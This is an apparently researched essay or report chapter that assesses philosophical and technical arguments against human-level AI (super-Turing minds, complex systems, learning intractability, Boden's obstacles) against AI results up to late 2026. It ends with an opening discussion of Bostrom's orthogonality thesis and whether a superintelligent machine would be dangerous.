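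There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. Suppose a program H could always do this. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

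A super-Turing machine is a hypothetical device that could solve problems of this kind, though nobody has built one. One example is the infinite-time Turing machine, which the mathematicians Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis described in 2000. It can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on working. To find out whether a program halts, it runs the program through all those steps and checks whether it stopped.

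In his 2012 commentary on Chalmers, Bringsjord argued that ordinary machines can never create super-Turing ones. If each generation of AI builds the next, a sequence that starts with ordinary computers will only ever produce ordinary machines, so he concluded that it never reaches superintelligence. He added that people are already super-Turing, in which case ordinary AI cannot even reach the human level.

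Chalmers made four replies. The first was that intelligence does not depend on computational class. If people are Turing-level systems, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all in the same class, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the highest intelligence possible within it. Ordinary machines in that class could be much more intelligent than Einstein.

Chalmers's second reply was that the mathematics rules out an ordinary AI creating a super-Turing machine only if the AI has nothing to work with except its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an ordinary AI with laboratory equipment might observe and manipulate them, and build a super-Turing machine out of them.

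Third, Chalmers saw little reason to think that people are super-Turing. Bringsjord did not defend that claim in the commentary, but elsewhere he has appealed to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out the usual form of the argument, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed. For any sound set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list, there is a true sentence that the axioms cannot prove. Lucas argued that a person whose mind was equivalent to such a system could still see that the unprovable sentence was true, so the mind must be more than the system.

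But people can see that the sentence is true only if they know that the axioms are free of contradiction. They may know this about a short list of axioms, though nobody could know it about a system as complicated as a human mind. A person could therefore be equivalent to such a system and be unable to recognise its unprovable sentence as true. Chalmers also holds that arguments of this type fail.

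His fourth reply was that even if people are super-Turing, AI need not stay at the Turing level. People are part of nature, so some natural process would have to give them the extra ability, and engineers could try to use the same process in a machine.

The futurist Michael Anissimov made a similar complaint in the other reply printed with Bringsjord's chapter. He found no basis for the claim that human minds exceed Turing machines, and he attributed its appeal to a wish to see humans as special, like the older belief that people are separate from the animals. He also cited the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. The thesis does not settle the matter, because Bringsjord denies that human thought is wholly a step-by-step procedure. In the chapter, unlike in the commentary, Bringsjord only needed it to be possible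 that human minds exceed Turing machines, since he was using that possibility to show that human-level AI is not certain.

Neither reply mentions a further difficulty. For any finite list of questions, some ordinary program gives all the right answers, so super-Turing ability makes a difference only across infinitely many cases. A person answers a finite number of questions in a lifetime, so even if their mind were super-Turing, some ordinary program would match everything they ever did, although engineers might have no way to find it.

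The main argument therefore assumes that superintelligence must be super-Turing. Bostrom's definition does not require this, and no human job calls for a general solution to the halting problem. Mathematicians cannot tell whether some short programs will ever stop. The argument would apply to every kind of ordinary computer, however little it resembled a person, but it shows only that such a computer cannot do certain things that people have never been seen to do either.

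### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because of the kind of system the brain is. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, examined their book closely. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds four premises in it:

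1. AI is the application of mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in a way that predicts its behaviour.

If all four are true, AGI is impossible, and so is superintelligence.

Rapaport points out that the first premise is about the brain's functions. A machine might carry out those functions in a way that has nothing to do with neurons, which casts doubt on the third premise. He defines AI as the study of how much of cognition can be computed, and this definition does not mention the brain.

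The second premise uses "complex" in a technical sense. Averaging a complex system over time and space loses information about it, and its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of its history. Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is complex in this sense. But he notes that the complex-systems specialists Landgrebe and Smith cite describe such systems as "algorithmic" and reject the idea that they are incomprehensible. He also asks whether thinking must be complex just because the brain is.

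His main objection to the third premise is based on the difference between simulating and emulating. In his terms, one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. Most AI researchers want only to simulate. There is also no generic brain to copy, and human abilities vary widely, so an AGI would only have to perform within the human range.

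Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Rapaport replies that human drivers have no such reliability, and that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents. In his view, people also get by with partial models of the world, because a mind that tried to consider everything would be too overwhelmed to act. An AGI may need partial models as much as we do.

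The difficulty with the fourth premise is the word "impossible". Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith cite that proof as an example of mathematical impossibility but, as Rapaport observes, give no comparable proof about complex systems. They show only that no known type of mathematical model works. To rule out future ones, they argue that a breakthrough would have to go even further than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it impossible. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, but their descendants invented it.

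Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a proof when they argue that any approximate model of a complex system will drift away from reality exponentially fast. This is true of the weather, where a tiny error in today's measurements ruins a forecast for next month. But a weather model that gets next month wrong still produces realistic weather. Similarly, an approximate model of your brain would soon stop predicting what you will say next, but it might go on saying things that are just as sensible, which is all that Chalmers's argument from brain emulation requires.

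Landgrebe and Smith's argument about language has fared worse. They hold that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network that responds appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood anything. He also accused it of "bloviating" and thought AGI would need older methods of programming reasoning and common sense as well. If Landgrebe and Smith reply that fluent conversation is not mastery, they will need another test of mastery that machines fail.

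The argument depends most on its third premise. Without it, even if the fourth were a proven theorem, it would rule out only machines that copy the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reject other strategies later in their book, but on Rapaport's reading they do so by finding fault with each existing research project, which cannot rule out a project that nobody has tried. He compares them to someone who argues that no ladder could be long enough to reach the moon, when people can go by rocket. Similarly, engineers built aeroplanes without understanding feathers.

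### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers published what they presented as a proof that learning from data, as today's AI systems do, cannot produce AGI in practice (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and hence that a machine could think in principle, but they argue that finding the right program would take too long. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys".

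They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can sample as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, without errors or bias, and can use any machine-learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some set length, that behaves in a roughly human way. The standard for success is low. When the program meets a situation s, the probability that it picks a behaviour a person might choose must be at least

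|B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that are human-like in situation s, and n measures how complicated the situations are. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She can sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as her chance of finding one doesn't shrink faster than that limit.

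van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their proof links it to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which complexity theorists already knew to be hard. In that problem, a source produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to determine which. If Dr Ingenia had a method that always worked, somebody could train it on these strings and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would reveal the first case, and failure would point to the second. Her method would therefore solve a problem for which, if the usual assumptions of complexity theory are right, no efficient method exists.

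The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he explains that the same symbol has two meanings. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce it as the pattern of human behaviour in different situations, but in the proof they use it for any pattern that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour might be useless on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and so might not solve that hard problem. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn every efficiently sampled pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

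To show how badly the proof fails, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection for testing image recognition. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

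The underlying mistake is to assume that a particular case must be hard because the general problem is hard. The routing problem with a thousand cities is easy if they all lie along one straight road. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, most randomly generated moves on a chessboard would be illegal, and people who know the rules do not make them. Learning systems have built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others, and the right tendencies can make a structured problem manageable. Image-recognition networks worked so well partly because their design suits natural images.

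One could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can follow an algorithm that scrambles a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But nobody would say that a machine lacked human-level intelligence because it could not guess the key. Guerzhoy also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since they often need pen and paper, and the written steps would make their behaviour easier to learn. A successful repair would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and accepts that human behaviour may be intractable to learn.

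van Rooij and colleagues have an answer to people who point to the success of current AI. They argue that performance cannot keep scaling up as situations get more complicated, so impressive results on today's tasks do not refute them. This is correct as far as it goes, because results about NP-hardness describe how difficulty grows as a problem gets larger without limit. For the same reason, they do not show that any particular size of problem is out of reach. The situations that people deal with are limited in size, and the theorem gives no figure for how complicated a situation must be before learning fails.

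Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from our own existence. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP or people exist only by an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than believe in the accident. It is easier to deny that the task is intractable. The accident is also less absurd than it sounds, since Shulman and Bostrom's point about lucky planets applies here. And evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success shows only that some process can produce minds.

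The theorem also covers only learning by imitation. A chess program that improves by playing against itself does not need to find the moves a person would make. Similarly, a machine that learns by trial and error on problems whose answers it can check, as in much of mathematics and programming, does not need to copy human solutions. So even a repaired proof would leave open whether machines could surpass people at such work without becoming much like them.

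## Boden's practical obstacles, set against what AI systems have done

In her 2016 interview with Oxford University Press, Margaret Boden objected that human-level AI would be "too difficult, and also too expensive". Her objection is practical and does not rest on a theorem, so what AI systems have done since then bears on it directly.

### What Boden thought was too hard

Boden expected computers to become far more powerful but thought this would not be enough. "We need powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware," she said. In *Human-level AI*, the abstract of a talk, she named relevance as one key obstacle and described it as a conceptual version of the frame problem.

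McCarthy and another computer scientist, Patrick Hayes, described the original frame problem in 1969. Suppose a robot that reasons by logic knows the door is shut, and then paints the table. It cannot deduce that the door is still shut unless a programmer adds a rule that painting a table does not change whether a door is shut. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, the robot might need up to 100,000 such rules, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged. Programmers have since found compact ways to write these rules.

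The harder, conceptual version is to explain how anyone finds the few beliefs that matter without first checking all the others. Someone who hears that a flight is cancelled thinks at once of the hotel booking and the friend waiting at the airport, and never considers the price of tea. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) imagined a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb. The bomb goes off while the robot is proving that moving the battery will not change the colour of the walls. The engineers teach the next robot to ignore irrelevant facts, but the bomb goes off while that robot is listing the thousands of facts it has decided to ignore.

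Boden's talk also listed as obstacles the difficulty of computer vision and the lack of a semantic web, a planned layer of labels that would encode the meaning of web pages in a form programs could reason with. She saw language as another obstacle, and told Bealing in 2018 that it was "sheer fantasy" to think a machine could ever converse richly and subtly with an educated person about matters of human interest.

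Even if engineers built all these abilities, they would still have to combine them. Boden pointed out in 2016 that AI already beat people at many tasks, but each system was very narrow. The pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s had wanted a single system that combined vision, language, learning, creativity and movement to work on many kinds of problem, and most researchers had given up on that goal. *An artificial threat?* (2016), Physics World's review of Boden's book *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016), reports her view that general AI would almost certainly need to combine AI's existing approaches, from neural networks to programmed logic, and probably new ones too.

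Boden's most demanding premise was that nobody could build such an AI without "a complete theoretical understanding" of how the human mind works. Psychologists are nowhere near that understanding, so if the premise is true, AGI is very far away however much money companies spend.

### Tests that sceptics set in advance

Boden's statement about conversation is unusual because a reader can check it. Two other sceptics gave more explicit tests. In their 2012 chapter, Bringsjord and his co-authors chose automatic programming, which they thought should be ideally suited to computers. In 2020, Etzioni published four warning signs in *MIT Technology Review* and called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

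| Test | Set by | What would count as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program from a mathematical description | Bringsjord and co-authors, 2012 | Producing a program for functions as simple as those in a first programming course |
| Framing a learning problem | Etzioni, 2020 | Turning a motive into a plan, setting targets, collecting and labelling data, and using feedback |
| Driving | Etzioni, 2020 | Driving at human level, including in unusual situations |
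| Medicine | Etzioni, 2020 | Approximating a doctor's whole range, including interviewing patients, considering complications and consulting colleagues |
| A limited Turing test | Etzioni, 2020 | Holding a substantive dialogue on a rich topic |

Etzioni did not count success at games as a canary, because people had done most of the work by framing the problem for systems such as AlphaGo, which beat human champions at Go. He also left out the full Turing test, since a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. He expected "ample time" between the first collapsed canary and human-level AI. A critic argued in an online *Response to Oren Etzioni* that a machine able to do everything a doctor does would be so close to AGI that anyone who had waited for it would have started too late.

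Etzioni chose his signs by judgement and called them illustrative. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic method, in which experts map how possible advances depend on one another and look for those that would make many others possible. Nobody has a map good enough to estimate how long after a given sign AGI would arrive. The outcomes are therefore better evidence about what was too difficult for AI than about when AGI might arrive.

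### Programs and proofs

Bringsjord's test is the easiest to settle. He and his co-authors wrote that no machine could take a standard mathematical description of a function on the whole numbers and produce a program to compute it. Vinge, replying in the same book, Eden and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*, suspected that computers in 2012 could already do this about as well as people. A typical exercise would be to write a program that computes f(n), the number of primes up to n, so that f(10) is 4. Current models routinely write programs like this and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

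Bringsjord and his co-authors asked for a program to compute an arbitrary function, which nobody could supply in every case. For example, let f(n) be 1 if the nth program on some list eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. This function is well defined, but no program can compute it, because such a program would solve the halting problem. No human programmer could pass a test that included it. AI systems have passed the version of the test that students face.

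By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). But about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so being able to write programs has not made AI able to run a software project alone.

Mathematical research requires much more than a first programming course. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. That same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s.

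The VP ≠ VNP result concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. If the rows of the table are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each quantity is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion terms, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes only several thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, noted that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

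Boden did not list mathematics among her obstacles, but these proofs bear on the problem of relevance. At every point in a hard proof, one could write down a vast number of true statements, and almost all of them lead nowhere. A system that could not tell promising ideas from useless ones would never finish. But in mathematics, unlike in most work, a checker can determine for certain whether an attempt has succeeded, so it is practical to make a great many attempts. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on its solution to a famous problem about fluid flow.

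### Relevance and the choice of problems

Language models deal with relevance in a way that the logic-based researchers of 1969 did not have available. To produce the next word, a model gives each earlier word a numerical score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight of word i is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

If three words score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first word has about seven times as much influence as either of the others. A real model repeats this many times, and training on huge amounts of text, rather than hand-written rules about what matters, determines how it scores the words. The model does not get stuck like Dennett's robots because it estimates relevance instead of deducing it.

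How often an estimate is wrong, though, seems to depend on who frames the question. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

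Epoch AI (November 2026) got a much less favorable result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

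The two results are compatible because the physics problems were well defined. Someone had already decided what to ask and which facts the answer depended on. The models had to make more of those decisions themselves on Epoch's tasks, where picking out the key findings meant judging what was relevant. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 also roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but they are 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on work that nobody has set out as a test.

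Epoch set a demanding standard, and its tasks come from a single small organisation with unusual work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. The result is strong evidence against the claim that public models can replace a good researcher, but an average of 82% hardly suggests that the remaining difficulty is insurmountable.

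It also bears on Etzioni's first warning sign, a machine that frames its own learning problems. Etzioni's example was a teenager who wants to drive to be independent, decides to take lessons and practise at weekends, notices that parallel parking needs work, and learns from each badly angled attempt. AI systems now do several of these things. Jaffe and Sherburn found that they can choose which experiments to run and draw conclusions from the results. But people gave them the goal.

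Outsiders often find it hard to tell how much else people contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, whose former team at the University of Copenhagen had similar unpublished findings, thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. AI systems have made some progress toward Etzioni's first canary, or warning sign, but a discovery whose starting point is in dispute cannot show that they have reached it.

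### Conversation

Boden's prediction about conversation has proved the least accurate. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona.

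Five minutes of chat is much less than Boden had in mind. A test closer to hers used an older and weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser gave GPT-3 extra training on Dennett's writings, then asked the model and Dennett the same ten philosophical questions. Experts on Dennett's work saw his answer to each question among four from the model. They identified it 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but even on such subtle philosophical matters they mistook one of the model's answers for his about half the time.

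Neither experiment shows that the machine understood anything, and single answers to philosophical questions are not a conversation. But Boden's claim was about what a machine could do in conversation, and more than a billion people now use AI, many of them to discuss the kinds of things she said a machine never could. Someone may reasonably find these conversations shallow or too flattering, but the idea of having them with a machine can no longer be dismissed as a fantasy.

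In Etzioni's example of a limited Turing test, he told Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer. The example comes from the Winograd schemas, a set of sentences that require common sense to work out what a word such as "it" refers to. A commenter on the *Response to Oren Etzioni* pointed out that the language model GPT-2 had already raised the score on these sentences from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2019 several language models with extra training on such sentences had passed 90%.

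Research systems had therefore nearly matched people on the schemas before Etzioni used a schema to show how little machines understood. He tested a household product, which was well behind the research. Another commenter fairly pointed out, in Etzioni's defense, that a fixed set of short puzzles is much easier to train for than a conversation with an expert who is trying to catch the machine out. But Etzioni's own condition was a substantive dialogue on a rich topic, and current models meet it.

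### Seeing, driving and moving

Computer vision has improved enormously but is still less dependable than human sight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, still listed reliably interpreting everyday scenes among the things that people do effortlessly and machines struggle with. ClockBench, a test that Alek Safar published in September 2025, asked eleven leading models to read analogue clocks. People got 89% right and the best model 13%. Two months earlier, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Newer models are better at seeing, but the example shows that success at hard problems does not guarantee success at easy ones.

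Adversarial images cause a more systematic kind of failure. These are pictures altered so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image-recognition network gives them completely wrong labels. Critics concluded that such networks have no real grasp of what they classify. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this by training a new network only on altered pictures with the wrong labels, so that a picture that looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". The new network recognised ordinary cats and dogs fairly well, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the failures to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack intelligence. The comparison is fair as far as intelligence goes, but such failures could still endanger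 pedestrians.

Self-driving cars seem to be safer than human drivers in the areas where Waymo runs them. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human drivers on similar roads and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Etzioni had worried about unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street, and such situations still cause trouble. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and later that month many of them came to a halt in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights. The cars also work only in areas that the company has chosen, so this warning sign has appeared in some cities but not in the rest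 of the world.

Robots are further behind. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Models designed for robots do better on narrower work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that success rate, a robot that handled one part a minute would fail about every 25 minutes.

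### Doctors

Etzioni accepted in 2020 that AI could already analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy. His test was the rest of the job. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that covers a good part of it. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, which is much harder than choosing a diagnosis from a complete summary. Microsoft AI (October 2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, gives these results:

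| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the hard cases. The journal published those cases because they were so difficult, and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller but still large.

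A simulated patient answers every question and does not panic, lie or forget. The study measured only diagnosis, while Etzioni also wanted a machine that could deal with complications, colleagues and unforeseen circumstances. So AI has outperformed the average generalist at what many people would consider the most intellectual part of medicine, but it has not yet shown that it could do a doctor's whole job.

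### Whether AGI has already arrived

Most AI systems in Boden's day did only one thing. GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved the physics problems, also helped an engineer decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours (AFP, *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, October 2026). A slightly later version controlled the simulated humanoid. This is a large step toward the single system that the pioneers wanted, a goal Boden thought most researchers had abandoned.

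In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that artificial general intelligence already exists. They wrote that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either, and that it does not require thinking as humans do. They also argued that people credit one another with general intelligence on weaker evidence than AI systems have provided.

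The argument works against anyone who denies that the models have any general intelligence. But it sets the standard at what an individual person can do, and Boden's prediction was about matching people in all areas. That would include matching Epoch's employees, and no public model met their standard. By that stricter definition AGI had not arrived by November 2026, so someone can accept most of what the commentary says about current models without agreeing that human-level AI exists.

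Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the question in this form. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and point out that there are countless goals and environments, with no uniquely correct way to weigh them. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. The invented scores below show why the weights matter.

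| | Proving theorems | Housework | Average, equal weights | Average, housework counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Person | 20 | 80 | 50 | 65 |

The machine is more intelligent if the weights are equal, but the person is if housework counts three times. The choice of weights is not a fact about either of them. If this is right, AI will not reach the human level on any particular day. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that anyone who waits for machines to become just like us before expecting them to surpass us may be caught off guard.

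They conclude from this that sceptics cannot use one bizarre failure to show that a system lacks general intelligence, and enthusiasts cannot use a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, to show that it has broad abilities. Both sides often break this rule. Under it, the clocks and the Riemann hypothesis both prove very little. Epoch's result is harder to dismiss because the models fell short on every task, though the tasks all came from one workplace.

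The lack of a single scale matters less for superintelligence. A machine that did better than people at both theorems and housework would rank higher however the two were weighted. Bostrom's definition requires something close to this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from the brain. The argument about scales does not establish this prediction about how long the gaps will last. In language and programming, gaps that looked permanent to serious researchers closed within a decade.

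### Which of Boden's premises survive

Boden's premise that truly human-level AI would require a complete theory of human psychology has fared worst, and it is the one that would have kept AGI out of reach for longest. Engineers have built systems that converse, program and prove theorems without such a theory, by training networks on text and on problems with answers that a computer could check. They also lack a complete theory of the networks. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's researchers are moving away from trying to explain the networks fully, because a complete account has proved so difficult. Boden could have replied that nobody has built truly human-level AI, which was the subject of her premise. But AI systems now have most of the abilities she thought would depend on a theory of psychology, and there is no obvious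 reason why the remaining ones should need it.

The semantic web similarly turned out to be unnecessary. Nobody finished building it, and the models learned from ordinary web pages instead.

Boden's case was stronger on ideas and hardware. She told Bealing that advances at the time came from having enough computing power to use theories from the 1980s. New ideas have mattered a great deal since then. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do, and that most of the Claude models released that year took less computing power to train than outsiders had assumed. But these ideas were about how to train networks and owed little to any theory of the human mind. Boden also expected that general AI would have to combine several approaches. That holds up fairly well in mathematics, where neural networks find the proofs and a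 program built on formal logic checks them.

Boden was right that the project would be expensive, but so far she has been wrong that the expense would stop it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). They plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Not all of that is for AI, and hardly any of it is for AGI as such. It pays for products that people already use, which Boden's argument did not allow for. The money could still run out. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring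 in.

Relevance remains the strongest of Boden's obstacles, though in a weaker form than she gave it. Machines can find what matters in a problem that somebody else has framed, often better than experts can. They are worse at deciding what the problem is, noticing which of their results are important, and recognising when a person has done better. Vision and movement also remain unreliable. Boden took difficulties like these as reasons to think that human-level AI would probably never exist. Researchers can now measure these shortfalls, and several other obstacles on her list have shrunk or disappeared, so the record gives much more support to the view that human-level AI has not arrived yet than to the view that it never will.

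## Whether an AI more capable than people would be dangerous

Whether a machine more capable than people would be dangerous depends on what it would do and whether people could stop it. Bostrom, Russell and Yampolskiy each make part of the case for danger. Etzioni and Boden reject that case, mainly because they think it wrongly assumes that machines would have purposes of their own.

A machine could endanger people without beating them at everything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. So the lack of a single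 scale of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel emphasise, would not protect people.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind, though people often assume it would be. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

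Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny on that definition, since the same skill can serve many different ends. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

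Bostrom argues that even if moral facts exist, a superintelligence might not discover them and act on them, because a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. That preference may be irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

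The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of our goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing us. Russell accepts that it might well understand, but replies that the machine would have no reason to treat that trouble as a problem if nobody had made avoiding it part of its objective.

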